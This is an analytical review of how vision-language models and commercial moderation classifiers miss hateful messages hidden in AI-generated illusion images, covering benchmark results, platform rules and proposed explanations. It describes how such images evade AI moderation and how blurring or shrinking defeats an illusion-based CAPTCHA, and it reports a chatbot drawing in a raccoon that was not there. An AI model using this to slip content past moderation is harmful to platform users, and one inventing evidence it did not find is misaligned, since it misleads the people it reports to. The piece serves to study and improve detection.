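Qu and colleagues call their main measure accuracy, but it counts only how often a classifier detects hateful images, so a classifier that labeled every picture hateful would score 100%. The detection rates therefore mean little without the false alarm rates, which the researchers report in an appendix and describe as consistently low.

Several models had false-alarm rates that were high relative to their detection rates. GPT-4o flagged about as many pictures with hidden digits as with hidden hate messages, so its few detections are no evidence that it noticed the messages. GPT-4V flagged the digits more often than the hate messages. LLaVA-Next's best results are also close to its 9% false-alarm rate, if that rate comes from the same instructions. The Gemini models flagged few hateful images but almost no harmless ones, so their detections are more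 likely to be genuine.

Q16's lead also shrinks. It flagged 20.9% of the images with hidden words and 17% of those with hidden digits, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap for symbols is somewhat larger and probably real. But Q16 still flagged about 19% of the images whose message the labelers could see only after blurring or shrinking them. Much of the time, it may have been reacting to something in the scene, such as smoke or a ruined building.

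Such a classifier would be hard to use on a platform. If users uploaded 10,000 hidden-content images and 100 of them were hateful, Q16 would, at the measured rates, catch about 23 of the hateful images and wrongly flag about 1,680 of the others. Reviewers would have to look at more than 70 flagged images for every hateful one they found.

Several classifiers also did badly when nothing was hidden. Omni flagged only one of the 23 plain phrases and one of the 39 plain symbols, so hiding them could hardly have lowered its score. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* describes Omni as based on GPT-4o, which flagged all 62. If hate was already a text-only category in Omni when Qu and colleagues ran their test, Omni was not checking the images for hate.

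By contrast, hiding the symbols made a large difference for Gemini 2, which detected 89.7% of the plain symbols but only 4.3% of the hidden ones. Microsoft's multimodal service fell from 43.6% to 0.2%. In the study, some commercial classifiers were poor at recognizing hateful pictures of any kind, and models that recognized the plain symbols usually missed the hidden ones.

GPT-4o's perfect score on plain messages deserves little weight because GPT-4o selected those messages, but its near-total failure on hidden versions of them is still informative. The percentages for plain messages are imprecise because each phrase is worth 4.3 percentage points and each symbol picture 2.6.

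Some pictures in the dataset would not break a platform's rules. The symbols include the Iron Cross and Pepe the Frog, which also have non-hateful uses. Without a caption, a reviewer might reasonably allow some of them. This could explain part of the failure on plain symbols, but not why detection falls so sharply when the same symbols are hidden.

The VLMs in the study are now several generations old. Even the best model on GestaltBench in 2026 missed most of the hidden words, which is some evidence that the weakness persisted. But that benchmark did not test moderation, and its models are not the newest available now. Companies also change commercial classifiers without renaming them. OpenAI, for example, plans to keep upgrading the model behind its moderation service and warns developers that they may have to adjust rules that rely on its scores.

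The study tested individual products on one picture at a time. A large platform may use its own classifiers and combine their scores with captions, user reports and an account's history. An image that every classifier passes could still draw attention because a known extremist account posted it. The results therefore do not show what share of hidden hate images would stay online on any particular platform.

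### Company responses, platform rules and law

Qu and colleagues told the companies behind the commercial services about the weaknesses, but their paper reports no response.

Platform rules already cover much of this content in principle. CyberWell quotes TikTok's policy, which bans content that breaks its hate speech rules "even if it's AI-generated". Meta removes posts that violate its rules regardless of how they were made, and YouTube and X have general rules against hateful content. These rules concern what a post expresses, so a swastika hidden in a street scene should still break them. The ADL also considers such pictures technically in violation of hate policies, but notes that platforms may lack an explicit rule on hateful AI-generated images.

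Many of the newer rules on AI images require only disclosure that the image is AI-generated. TikTok requires labels on realistic AI-generated scenes, and since March 2026 X has suspended users from its revenue-sharing program for posting unlabeled AI images of armed conflict. Viewers can learn from such a label that a scene is AI-generated, but not that it contains a hidden slogan.

Enforcement is uneven even for content that is easier to see. Platforms removed 63.5% of the posts in CyberWell's collection, with rates from 88.2% on TikTok to 20% on X. CyberWell attributes TikTok's rate to its explicit rules on AI-generated content, but four companies are too few to separate the effect of the rules from other differences. The posts that stayed online mostly used coded language, humor or stereotypes rather than open hatred. The most widely shared post in research by the Center for Countering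 Digital Hate was a set of AI-generated scenes of smiling Nazis running concentration camps. The Sun Journal reported that the post had received more than half a million views even though X had limited its visibility.

Whether a hate symbol is legal depends on the country and the message. Displaying a swastika is generally a crime in Germany but generally protected speech in the United States. In the UK, platforms must carry out a "suitable and sufficient" assessment of the risk of illegal content on their services, according to a GNET (2025) article on the country's Illegal Content Codes of Practice. The article also discusses how illegal content remains difficult to define, and a half-visible symbol without a caption makes this harder.

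In May 2026, the UK regulator Ofcom announced that it would recommend hash matching for finding intimate images shared without consent, including sexual deepfakes (Ofcom, 2026). Biometric Update's *UK regulator backs automated systems to detect explicit deepfakes* points out that generators can rapidly produce variants that evade existing databases. The same is true of hidden hate images, so a platform could fully follow a hash-matching recommendation and still miss every newly generated image.

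## 2024 to 2026: testing vision-language models on hidden content

A moderation system that lets through an image with a hidden slur may have missed the word, or may have read it and applied the wrong rule. Five benchmarks, which are sets of test pictures with known answers, measure only whether VLMs can name what is hidden. The hidden content is mostly harmless words, animals and objects.

### Choosing from a list

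The largest of the five is IllusionBench, which Hemmat, Davies and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Hidden in Plain Sight*. They made its 32,505 images by embedding 48 object shapes, 39 company logos and 456 icons in 11 kinds of scene, such as a forest or a medieval village. They told each VLM that the picture contained a shape and had it choose one answer from a list of all the shapes and scenes. They scored each model only on shapes it recognized in plain form, so unfamiliar logos didn't lower its score.

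Most of the fourteen models found the hidden shape in 10 to 30% of the images. GPT-4o beat every open model on all three sets. Nearly all the models named the scene more reliably than the shape. Showing them solved examples made little consistent difference. LLaVA-Next reached 97.9% after a single example, but only when the example contained the same shape as the test image, apparently because it copied the label.

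*Illusory VQA* (Rostamkhani, Ansari and colleagues, 2024) tested models on pictures with hidden digits, clothes or animals, ten kinds of each. It also included pictures with nothing hidden and offered "no illusion" as an answer, so guessing would be right about 9% of the time. GPT-4o got 37.5% of the digit pictures right, compared with 96.7% for people. On animals, it recognized essentially every plain picture but only 34.9% of the hidden ones, while an ordinary CLIP model got 42.6% and people got 93.0%. Clothes were harder for both models and people, probably because the source pictures are tiny and a coat looks much like a pullover. GPT-4o led the models with 16.7%, and people got 74.6%. Even on the plain versions, no model exceeded 67.3%.

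Some of these scores don't come from reading the hidden content. LLaVA-1.5 scored 9.0% on the digits, and its other published measures match those of a model that gives the same answer for every picture.

The same researchers also hid strings of three to five characters, this time without a list of answers. They measured the character error rate:

(wrong + missing + extra characters) / characters in the correct answer

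If the hidden string is K7RP and the model answers COFFEE, four characters are wrong and two are extra, so the error rate is 6/4, or 150%. GPT-4o's rate was 169% and people's was 13%. A rate above 100% is possible only if many answers are longer than the hidden string, so GPT-4o often produced other text instead of misreading a letter or two.

### Open questions

Models did much worse on hidden content when they had no list to choose from. *SemVink* introduced HC-Bench, a set of 112 images, half with a hidden word and half with a hidden object. Some of the words are in Chinese characters or other non-Latin scripts. The researchers asked eleven VLMs what each picture contained and whether anything else was hidden. The models had to give the exact word, but only the general category of an object.

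Eight of the eleven models, including o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, found nothing in any picture. The best result was Grok 3's 5.36% on objects, or three pictures out of 56. The researchers then included the answer in the question, asking, for example, whether the picture contained the silhouette of a cat. A yes would have been enough, but no model scored above 10.71% on objects or 5.36% on words. Telling the models to zoom out or adjust the contrast did not help either, but shrinking the pictures did.

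In March 2026, Tu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SMSP*, published IlluChar, which hides digits, letters and Chinese characters of different sizes. Some are in realistic scenes made with Stable Diffusion and ControlNet. Others are in noise, such as fine stripes whose texture changes slightly inside the character. Six VLMs and ten people took the test:

| | Plain characters | Large, in noise | Small, in noise | In scenes, all sizes |
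|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 89.1% | 3.1% | 26.0% | 3.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87.5% | 1.4% | 0.3% | 3.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 93.2% | 0.6% | 48.7% | 3.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 97.7% | 0.9% | 55.4% | 4.4% |
| GLM-4.5V | 95.3% | 1.3% | 75.7% | 4.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.9% | 1.7% | 74.4% | 5.2% |
| People | not reported | 98.9% | 100% | 99.0% |

In noise, five of the six models read small characters far better than large ones, whereas in an eye test large letters are easier to read. The sixth, Claude Sonnet 4.5, failed at every character size. Model size made little difference in realistic scenes, where the largest Qwen model did barely better than one with about a thirtieth as many parameters. Tu and colleagues also told the models to imagine squinting or stepping back, but this changed no model's average on the scenes by more than 1.7 percentage points.

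Accuracy depends a good deal on what is hidden. When Tu and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL-8B pictures of the kinds used in *Illusory VQA*, it named 34.0% of the animals but only 4.8% of the character strings. The animal figure is almost the same as GPT-4o's from 2024. A rough outline can be enough to recognize an animal, but telling a 6 from an 8 requires seeing small differences.

Pu and colleagues published GestaltBench, a benchmark of 3,613 images, in November 2026. Of these, 800 are ordinary animal photographs for comparison, and the rest belong to twelve tasks that require assembling a whole from parts. Three of the tasks hide words, phrases or animals in scenes made with ControlNet. The best models named 8.38% of the hidden words (people named 82.86%), 17.54% of the phrases (people 88.57%) and 5.03% of the animals (people 80.00%).

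The models missed hidden content even though they could make sense of the pictures. In the hidden-animal task, their descriptions matched the style of the scene more than 91% of the time. In one of the word pictures, white ornaments on a park bench spell "Faith". GPT-4o read the word, but GLM-5V-Turbo described seven ornate white objects that looked like chess pieces.

### Different models, different failures

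All the models do badly on hidden words, but on related tasks their results diverge widely. These are the scores of five of the eleven models on eight of the GestaltBench tasks, with the average over all twelve:

| Task | GPT-4o | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Qwen3.7-Plus | GLM-5V-Turbo | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden words | 4.57% | 2.03% | 8.38% | 4.57% | 4.31% | 82.86% |
| Hidden phrases | 7.89% | 0.88% | 14.04% | 5.26% | 2.63% | 88.57% |
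| Hidden animals | 1.56% | 1.39% | 2.95% | 0.69% | 2.95% | 80.00% |
| Animals in typed symbols | 47.35% | 0.93% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 68.57% |
| Figures in colored dots | 45.69% | 26.72% | 39.32% | 26.50% | 39.66% | 65.71% |
| Chinese text with parts covered | 0% | 0.95% | 78.10% | 74.29% | 60.00% | 62.86% |
| Phrases split between letters and their shadow | 18.50% | 28.00% | 20.50% | 78.50% | 73.00% | 77.14% |
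| Abstract portraits of known people | 0% | 3.96% | 7.93% | 6.10% | 7.01% | 57.14% |
| Average of all twelve tasks | 21.55% | 15.57% | 21.93% | 27.28% | 29.69% | 66.43% |

Pu and colleagues ranked the eleven models on each task and calculated how well the rankings agreed for every pair of tasks. If d is the difference between a model's two ranks and there are no ties, the rank correlation for n models is

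ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / ( n (n² − 1) )

The rank correlation is 1 if the two rankings are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. It averaged 0.164 over the 66 pairs of tasks. With eleven models, that corresponds to a model typically moving about 4.1 places between tasks, compared with about 4.5 for unrelated rankings. The lowest value, −0.690, was between animals in typed symbols and abstract portraits.

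The true agreement is probably somewhat higher. On one of the tasks with merged Chinese characters, nine models scored zero and the other two got a single picture right, so the ranking on that task is almost meaningless. The portrait scores may also depend on whether a developer has trained its model not to identify people. Still, the large differences in the table are not noise, and a model's success on one kind of ambiguous picture is a poor predictor of its success on another.

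Newer models are not reliably better. GPT-5.5 averaged 15.57%, below both GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, which averaged 22.25%. Most of the drop came from animals drawn in typed symbols, where GPT-5.1 scored 44.55% and GPT-5.5 scored 0.93%. Yet GPT-5.5 did best of the three on ordinary animal photographs. Between Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the score on partly covered Chinese text rose from 40.95% to 78.10%, while the score on mirrored text fell from 34.11% to 0.93%. Developers may not test for such abilities, so an update could remove one without anyone noticing.

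A platform that ran all eleven models together would have caught at most about half of the hidden words. The models' scores on hidden words add up to 50.26%, and their combined score would be that high only if no two of them had read the same picture. They must overlap to some extent, at least on the easiest pictures, so the combined score would be lower.

### Reporting illusions that are not there

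Models can also report a figure that is not there. HC-Bench cannot test for this error because all of its pictures contain something hidden. Most evidence on false reports comes from classic optical illusions, which are a different kind of picture but raise the same question of whether a model's answer comes from the image.

In *The Illusion-Illusion*, Ullman (2024) altered ten well-known illusions so that nothing about them was deceptive. For example, he replaced the drawing that can be seen as either a duck or a rabbit with a plain duck, and he replaced two lines that only look unequal with lines that really were unequal. GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini treated most of these ordinary pictures as illusions. When the question began with "In the following visual illusion", they did so for all or nearly all of them. They also reported illusions in some simplified drawings that Ullman had included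 only to check that the models could answer the question. Ten pictures are too few to estimate how often models make this mistake, but they show that a suggestion in the question can strongly affect the answer.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, tested this on a larger scale with 27 illusions and 15 models. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, two equal circles look unequal because large circles surround one and small circles surround the other. Models usually answer, correctly, that the two are the same size. The researchers then made versions in which the two circles differed in size. They asked each question in two opposite forms, "same?" and "different?", and gave a model credit only if it answered both correctly.

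Across all the illusions, GPT-5 scored 91.72% on the original figures and 4.45% on the altered ones. Removing the surrounding patterns gave a pair of control figures, on which it scored 96.55% and 52.24%. Sun and colleagues compared the two drops:

R = (91.72 − 4.45) / (96.55 − 52.24) = 87.27 / 44.31 = 1.97

GPT-5 therefore detected about half of the changes when the figure did not look like a famous illusion, and almost none when it did. The researchers conclude that it answered from memory. The ratio was 1.01 for Claude Opus 4.1, which they interpret as competition between memory and sight, and 0.13 for Qwen2.5-VL-3B. This small model's score fell from 22.41% to 14.07% on the illusions, but from 74.48% to 10.72% on the control figures, which they take as a sign of weak vision rather than memory.

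A model could produce part of this pattern simply by answering "same" to every illusion, which would be right for the originals and wrong for the altered figures. When the researchers told GPT-5 to ignore prior knowledge and compare carefully, its score on altered size illusions rose by 64 percentage points, but its score on the originals fell by 84. GPT-5 seems more likely to have switched its default answer than to have inspected the figures more closely. Either way, its answers depended more on the type of figure and the instruction than on the sizes of the circles.

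More recent models do better in some respects. For *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder* (2026), Watanabe tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 in October 2026 on 300 new drawings of 25 illusions. When he asked what was physically true of a drawing, Sonnet gave the illusory answer less than 1% of the time and almost always identified real differences of 10%. When he asked how the drawing looked, many of its answers followed the details that cause the illusion in people, and reversed when he reversed those details.

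For a few figures, though, both models reported the effect even when Watanabe had removed its cause. In the Kanizsa figure, three notched disks seem to outline a triangle. He turned the notches outward so that no triangle appeared, but the models still reported one in at least 90% of their answers. In an earlier check, summaries of the models' reasoning had included the illusion's name and its typical answer. False claims in the question also influenced Sonnet's answers. When the question falsely described one of two equal lines or shapes as larger, and the drawing contained no illusion, Sonnet chose that side in about 84% of the answers that named a side.

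The OBEY street picture could cause the same problem in a test of hidden words, because articles about it may be in a model's training data. New pictures avoid this problem, but a leading question can still produce a false report.

Written clues inside a picture can have a similar effect. For *Where’s the raccoon with the ham radio?* (Willison, 2026), the programmer Simon Willison had image generators draw crowded scenes containing a raccoon. He could not find one in the first picture. Claude Opus 4.7 reported that it had not found the raccoon in zoomed-in sections either, but insisted that there was one, apparently because an instruction card in the picture mentioned it. A reader later asked ChatGPT to circle the raccoon in one of the scenes, and it returned a version with a circled raccoon that was not in the original. This evidence is anecdotal, but it shows how a model can give a plausible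 answer even when a search has failed to support it.

### How far to trust the scores

Low scores on hidden content are hard to compare because the score a model could get by guessing differs from test to test. GestaltBench uses only 20 hidden words, including Love, Hope and Peace, with about 20 pictures of each. A model that always answered "Love" would score about 5%, and eight of the eleven models scored less than that. For hidden animals, always answering "cat" would score 16.7%, more than three times the best model's result. The models were evidently not making sensible guesses, and a future model could raise its score considerably just by guessing. Differences of a few points between such low scores are therefore weak evidence of which model sees better.

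GestaltBench also gives no credit for part of a word, and some models do recover parts of other targets. Gemini 2.5 Pro transcribed no mirrored Chinese phrase completely, though its answers contained some of the right characters. But this strict matching is probably not the main reason for the low scores on hidden words. Tu and colleagues combined text matching with a language model as judge and still measured scores of 3 to 5% in realistic scenes. When they checked 1,000 of the judge's decisions by hand, they found only five errors.

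The prompts revealed the task to the models. Pu and colleagues write at one point that models received no task-specific hints, but the prompts they list include a statement that parts of the scene form letters and a recommendation to view it as if from a distance. Scores would presumably be no higher without that help. The people in these studies also knew that something was hidden.

The human samples are small. *Illusory VQA* relied on three people per set and GestaltBench on seven, who between them saw 120 of its images, including 13 that none of them could solve. Hemmat and colleagues report that people recognized 95.6 to 97.2% of the shapes in IllusionBench, but warn against comparing this directly with the models' scores, because the participants had seen solved examples first. For a fairer comparison, Pu and colleagues gave three VLMs the same 60 questions two of their participants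 had answered. The models scored 18.33 to 30.00%, and the two people averaged 66.67%.

A more serious limit is that the five benchmarks do not cover the strongest models of late 2026. The newest OpenAI model in any of them is GPT-5.5. Pu and colleagues also allowed no tools and capped each answer at 1,024 tokens, which may have left little room for a model that reasons at length. A model that can run code could shrink or blur the picture itself, and that might change the result completely, since every model on HC-Bench exceeded 90% once the researchers had shrunk the images. Cropping would probably not help, because a word that spans the whole scene does not fit into a crop.

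Training could also make the benchmarks obsolete. After Rostamkhani and colleagues trained their CLIP model on 3,960 hidden-digit pictures, its accuracy on new ones rose from 15.3% to 91.8%. They published the training pictures, and anyone can make more with ControlNet. A future model might therefore score well only because its developer trained it on such pictures, and it might still miss other kinds of hidden figures.

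### Telling people from machines

Websites could use this gap between people and VLMs while it lasts. A CAPTCHA is a test meant to let people through and keep automated programs out, but VLMs have become good at the usual ones with traffic lights and buses. In 2025, Ding and colleagues proposed IllusionCAPTCHA, a version based on visual illusions.

Pu and colleagues built a prototype from four of their tasks. Each challenge is a grid of nine pictures, two to four of which contain a given target, such as a hidden zebra. The user has to select every picture that contains the target. A single mistake fails the grid, so someone who judges each picture correctly 95.5% of the time will get all nine right only about 66% of the time.

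Seven people and three VLMs attempted the same 16 new challenges, four of each kind:

| Hidden target | People | VLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Words in scenes | 96.43% | 0% |
| Animals in typed symbols | 78.57% | 0% |
| Animals in scenes | 32.14% | 0% |
| Animals in black-and-white fragments | 57.14% | 83.33% |
| All challenges | 66.07% | 20.83% |

The idea worked better for words than the overall figures indicate, because all of the models' successes came from the black-and-white fragments, which are easier for them than for people. A website would leave those out, and it would also have to drop the animals hidden in scenes, because people failed two-thirds of their attempts at them. On individual pictures, the models' F1 scores, which reflect both missed targets and false selections, were between 0.405 and 0.484, below the 0.5 they would have got by selecting all nine pictures every time.

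The evidence for security is weak because the three models made only 12 attempts at the hidden words. A program that solved one grid in five would still fail 12 times in a row about 7% of the time. A site would also have to limit retries, since a program with a success rate of just 5% has a 64% chance of passing at least once in 20 attempts.

The larger problem is that an attacker can alter the picture before submitting it to a VLM. Blurring or shrinking it takes a line or two of code, and the prototype has not been tested against such an attack. Pu and colleagues acknowledge that the prototype needs testing against attackers who adapt, and that people with impaired vision or a different first language need an alternative.

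## 2025 and 2026: explanations of why models miss hidden content

Blurring or shrinking a picture often lets a model read a hidden word it had missed, so the original file contained the word. Researchers have offered five explanations for the miss: the scene's fine detail, the encoder's training, the repetitiveness of large images, the model's single pass over the image, and the language model's priors. These concern different stages between the pixels and the answer, so more than one may be right.

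### Fine detail

Tu and colleagues began by measuring how much fine detail their test pictures contain. The Fourier transform gives a strength F(u, v) for the pattern that repeats u times across a picture and v times down it. They added up the squared strengths of all patterns with roughly the same overall frequency r:

E(r) = Σ |F(u, v)|², over all u and v with r ≤ √(u² + v²) < r + 1

The pictures are 1,000 pixels wide. Letter strokes 60 pixels wide, with gaps of the same width, would repeat about eight times across the picture and add energy near r = 8. A pavement texture that repeats every three pixels would add energy near r = 333. Pictures with hidden characters had far more energy than plain characters on white between r = 300 and r = 400, and above r = 500.

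Tu and colleagues then tested whether this detail affects CLIP's attention. They combined the encoder's self-attention weights into a map, took the 20% of the picture with the highest values, and calculated how much of that area lay on the characters. Nearly all of it did for plain characters, compared with 59.6% for hidden ones. The share for hidden characters rose to 73.7% when they gradually removed the high frequencies. They call this effect high-frequency attention bias.

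The filtering is better evidence than the energy measurement. CLIP models usually shrink a picture to 224 or 336 pixels a side, which can hold at most 112 or 168 cycles in each direction. If CLIP received these pictures at its usual size, texture at 300 cycles never reached it, so whatever interfered must have been coarser.

The attention figures are also hard to interpret. Even before filtering, more than half of the high-attention area lay on the characters, yet the VLMs in the same study missed nearly all the characters in scenes. In the OBEY street, the letters and the walkers' clothes occupy the same pixels, so an attention map cannot show which the encoder is responding to. Attention might also follow recognition instead of causing it. Zhang (2026) argues more generally in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* that attention maps do not establish whether a model uses the information in the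 places they highlight.

The size of a hidden character also seems to matter, separately from fine detail. Most models read small characters in noise much better than large ones, even though the textures were the same. Tu and colleagues' recovery method filters out fine detail and shrinks the picture. When they kept the filter but left out the shrinking, Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on large characters fell from 77.2% to 42.8%. A large character covers more patches, so the model may have more trouble combining them.

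#### Texture and shape

The idea that networks favor fine detail is older than VLMs. Geirhos and colleagues argued that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet are biased toward texture, and that relying more on shape makes them more accurate and robust. Shown the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin, such a network would tend to answer "elephant". *SemVink* proposes that VLMs have inherited this bias.

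However, current models can use shape when little else is available. Six of the eleven models on GestaltBench named animals correctly more often from black-and-white contour fragments than from ordinary photographs. Pu and colleagues suggest that the fragments may make the shape easier to pick out because they keep the animal's outline and suppress its texture. The comparison somewhat favors the fragments, because the researchers kept only 306 of 800 after discarding unrecognizable and damaged ones. Drawing animals in typed symbols also removes their fur, but the symbols add their own texture. Average accuracy was 14.47% on these drawings, compared with 76.56% on the fragments. Models may therefore have less trouble recognizing shapes than recognizing them when a strong texture competes.

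### Training on captions

Qu and colleagues trace the failure to what CLIP learned from captions. They computed CLIP embeddings for their hidden hate images and plotted them with t-SNE, which places similar embeddings close together on a flat map. The images clustered by carrier scene, regardless of the hidden message. Their embeddings were also more similar to the text describing the scene than to the hidden message. In one example, the words "Truck" and "Red Bricks" highlighted the right parts of a picture, but "Female Symbol" did not highlight the symbol hidden in it.

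The researchers attribute this partly to captions that focus on the obvious subject. Most of CLIP's training pictures are also from before 2021, when AI-generated images with hidden content were rare.

Some of this result was predictable. Stable Diffusion relies on CLIP's text encoder, so a close match between each picture and its scene description is partly built in. Pictures of the same scene also share most of their visible content, so they could cluster even if their embeddings contained some trace of the message. The map also shows one summary embedding per picture, whereas VLMs such as LLaVA receive a separate embedding for each patch.

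In the same study, Qu and colleagues collected about 3,000 pictures, half with hateful hidden messages and half with harmless ones, and trained classifiers to tell them apart. A simple classifier using CLIP's unmodified embeddings got 62.2% right, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy rose to 82.3% when training could also change CLIP itself. With a second training method, the same change raised accuracy from 63.7% to 93.8%. The pictures evidently contain enough information, and CLIP's design can extract it, but its original training left only a weak trace in the embeddings.

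The training and test pictures came from the same collection, so the classifier may have learned particular slurs and symbols instead of a general way to find hidden figures. Tu and colleagues saw a similar limit when they trained Qwen3-VL-4B on 2,500 pictures with hidden characters. The model improved on pictures like these but did about as well as before on other kinds of hidden pattern.

### Repetitive embeddings

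*SemVink* offers a different reason why shrinking helps. Large pictures produced about 1,000 visual tokens that were nearly identical to others (cosine similarity above 0.95), while pictures shrunk to between 32 and 128 pixels produced about ten. The paper suggests that the repeated background tokens make it hard for the model to pick out the few that carry the hidden figure.

But a large picture also has more tokens of every kind. A model that makes one token from each block of 28 by 28 pixels would make about 1,340 tokens from a square picture 1,024 pixels wide, and about 21 from one 128 pixels wide. In *SemVink*'s example, the large version had 666 repeated tokens in a row and the small one had ten. For this model, each run would be about half of its picture's tokens, so the small picture would be about as repetitive as the large one.

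Two other results count against repetition as the main cause. Shrinking pictures beforehand raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on *SemVink*'s hidden words from zero to 91.07%, even though the model scales every picture to one fixed size and so the number of tokens did not change. A blurring and sharpening filter, applied at full size, raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on characters in scenes from 3.8% to 44.8%, although blurring should make neighboring patches more alike and so lower accuracy if repetition were the main cause. The loss of fine detail explains both results more easily.

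Shrinking images may help less than *SemVink* reports. *ControlTrace* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on *SemVink*'s hidden objects and Latin-script words with Qwen2.5-VL-7B. At the best image size for each category, the model named 30.4% of the objects and 57.1% of the words, whereas every model in the original study exceeded 90%. *ControlTrace* used a different model and automatic scoring, which could reject general answers, such as "dinosaur", that a person would accept. The 57.1% is also imprecise because there were only 28 words. Even so, the model missed many words after shrinking had removed most of the detail and most of the tokens, so neither the detail nor the number of tokens can fully explain the misses.

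### A single look

People can change their view of a picture by squinting or moving back from the screen. All ten participants in Tu and colleagues' study did both without being told to, and with unlimited time they read about 99% of the hidden characters. When each picture appeared for only one second, their accuracy dropped to 60.0%. A VLM without image tools encodes the picture once, so telling it to imagine squinting doesn't change its input. This would explain why such instructions hardly help.

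This explanation also leaves out a lot, because people in the one-second result had little chance to adjust their view and still did far better than the models, whose averages were at most 28.5% in noise and 5.2% in scenes. A model doesn't strictly need a second look either. The CLIP model that Rostamkhani and colleagues trained on hidden digits learned to read most new ones while encoding each picture only once. People seem to compensate for a distracting scene by looking again, but a model could compensate in other ways.

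### Expectations about words

Liu and colleagues tested whether a model's knowledge of words helps it read hidden ones. They took 25 four-letter words and rearranged the letters of each into a string that is not a word, as one might turn FISH into HSIF. They generated 1,500 pictures of each type, using the same font and rendering procedure. They then tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the pictures with each of four recovery methods. Accuracy was 23.2 to 34.8 percentage points lower on the rearranged strings, depending on the method. With one method, it fell from 33.8% to 9.5%.

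The model apparently used what it had learned about English to complete partly legible words. Rearranging the letters also changes which shapes are adjacent, so Liu and colleagues do not attribute the whole drop to language.

Such expectations cannot explain why a model misses OBEY, because they should make a real word easier to read. The experiment does raise doubt about models' correct answers, which may be partly guesses. The same expectations could also help explain why models do so badly on random strings like those in *Illusory VQA*. The expectation that a street scene shows only a street might do more to hide a word, but rearranging letters does not test that.

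### Finding where the information is lost

The best-supported explanations are that fine detail in the picture distracts the encoder and that caption training taught the encoder to favor such detail. To check whether the language model is at fault instead, researchers could train a small classifier, called a probe, to read the hidden word from a VLM's internal signals. If the probe found the word in the encoder's output but the word was missing from the answer, the language model would be at fault, and if the probe failed, the encoder would be the more likely cause. The 62.2% that Qu and colleagues measured suggests the problem is in the encoder, but they probed only the summary embedding and tested only whether the message was hateful.

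In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026) used probes to study a different error, in which a model gives the familiar number of something instead of the true one. They tested models on 197 pairs of pictures, such as an ostrich and the same ostrich edited to have three legs. Qwen2.5-VL-3B counted correctly in 138 of the ordinary pictures but only 6 of the edited ones. In about half of its errors of this kind, a probe had assigned the true number a probability above 50% at some middle layer of the language model. For the 7B version, the share was 62.5%.

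The researchers also replaced the model's signals for an ordinary picture with those for the edited one, one layer at a time. This had little effect in the middle layers, but in the last third of the network it moved the answer toward the true count. The model had often encoded the third leg without using that information in its answer. The leg is in plain view, though, and nobody has shown that the same happens with a word spread across a whole scene.

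### How much answers depend on the picture

Zhang measured how far a model's answer changes when the part of the picture that a question asks about becomes blurred. If p(w) is the probability of each possible next word w before blurring and q(w) is the probability afterward, the measure is

Σ p(w) · ln( p(w) / q(w) )

The value is zero if nothing changes, and Zhang treats an answer as insensitive if the value is below 0.05. A model that went from 90% to 80% sure of "yes", with "no" as the only alternative, would score about 0.04, so its answer would still count as insensitive.

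Across six open VLMs and three benchmarks, 40% to 97% of answers were insensitive. Blurring the whole picture left only about 6% of Qwen3-VL-8B's answers insensitive, so the models were not ignoring the pictures altogether. They often seemed to rely on the rest of the scene, or on what such scenes usually contain.

Zhang trained probes on each model's encoder to tell blurred pictures from clear ones, using 83 questions classed as insensitive to blur. The probes were right 72 to 79% of the time, but the models' top answers changed on only 2 to 11% of the questions. Zhang concludes that the encoder registers the change and the language model fails to pass it on. This goes a little too far, since an encoder can register blur without recognizing the blurred object.

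Zhou and colleagues blurred whole pictures in seven steps, until even the outlines of objects were gone. Averaged over twelve benchmarks, three open models gave the same answer at every step for 28.7 to 48.1% of the questions. On RePOPE, which asks whether an object is present, 93.3% of these unchanged answers were correct, though one would expect them to be little better than guesses. Accuracy on all the questions at the strongest blur was 56.8%. A model can therefore get credit on a visual test for answers that do not depend on the details being tested.

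### Whether the findings hold beyond CLIP

The evidence on fine detail comes from more models than the rest. Tu and colleagues repeated their analysis on Qwen3-VL-8B, which has its own encoder, and on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Because Google does not make Gemini's internal signals available, they covered random parts of a picture and recorded how the output changed to find which parts influence an answer. In both models, removing fine detail shifted the emphasis toward the characters and improved accuracy.

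Qu and colleagues analyzed the embeddings of only one CLIP model, and both studies of how answers depend on the picture used only open VLMs. Closed models fail on hidden content about as badly as open ones, so they may fail for the same reason. Outsiders cannot confirm this because the developers of closed models disclose too little about the encoders and training data.

### What a description leaves out

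Models that miss a hidden figure usually still describe the rest of the scene correctly, so a fluent and accurate description is almost no evidence that the picture contains nothing else.

Suppose that one picture in 100 contains a hidden word, and that a model finds 8.38% of these words, the best rate on GestaltBench, and never reports a word that isn't there. If the model describes a picture without mentioning a hidden word, the chance that the picture contains one falls from 1% to 0.92%. If a person who finds 82.86% of the words sees none, the chance falls from 1% to 0.17%.

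A model's confidence does not reliably indicate when it is wrong. Zhang shows six questions that Qwen3-VL-8B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-1.5 all answered wrongly with more than 99% confidence, and blurring the relevant part of the picture barely affected their answers. Asking another model also helps less than one might expect, because models tend to overlook the evidence in the same pictures. When Zhang ranked the questions by how much blurring changed each model's answer, the rankings for different models had an average correlation of 0.40.

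## 2025 and 2026: methods for recovering hidden content, and their use in moderation

Telling a model to imagine squinting hardly helps it find a hidden word, but software can alter the picture before the model receives it. Researchers published several ways of doing this in 2025 and 2026, and most scored between 70% and nearly 100% on their inventors' own test pictures. These scores are a poor guide to how well the methods would work in moderation, because most of the tests used only pictures with hidden content, and nearly all the pictures people upload have none.

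### Blurring, contrast and size

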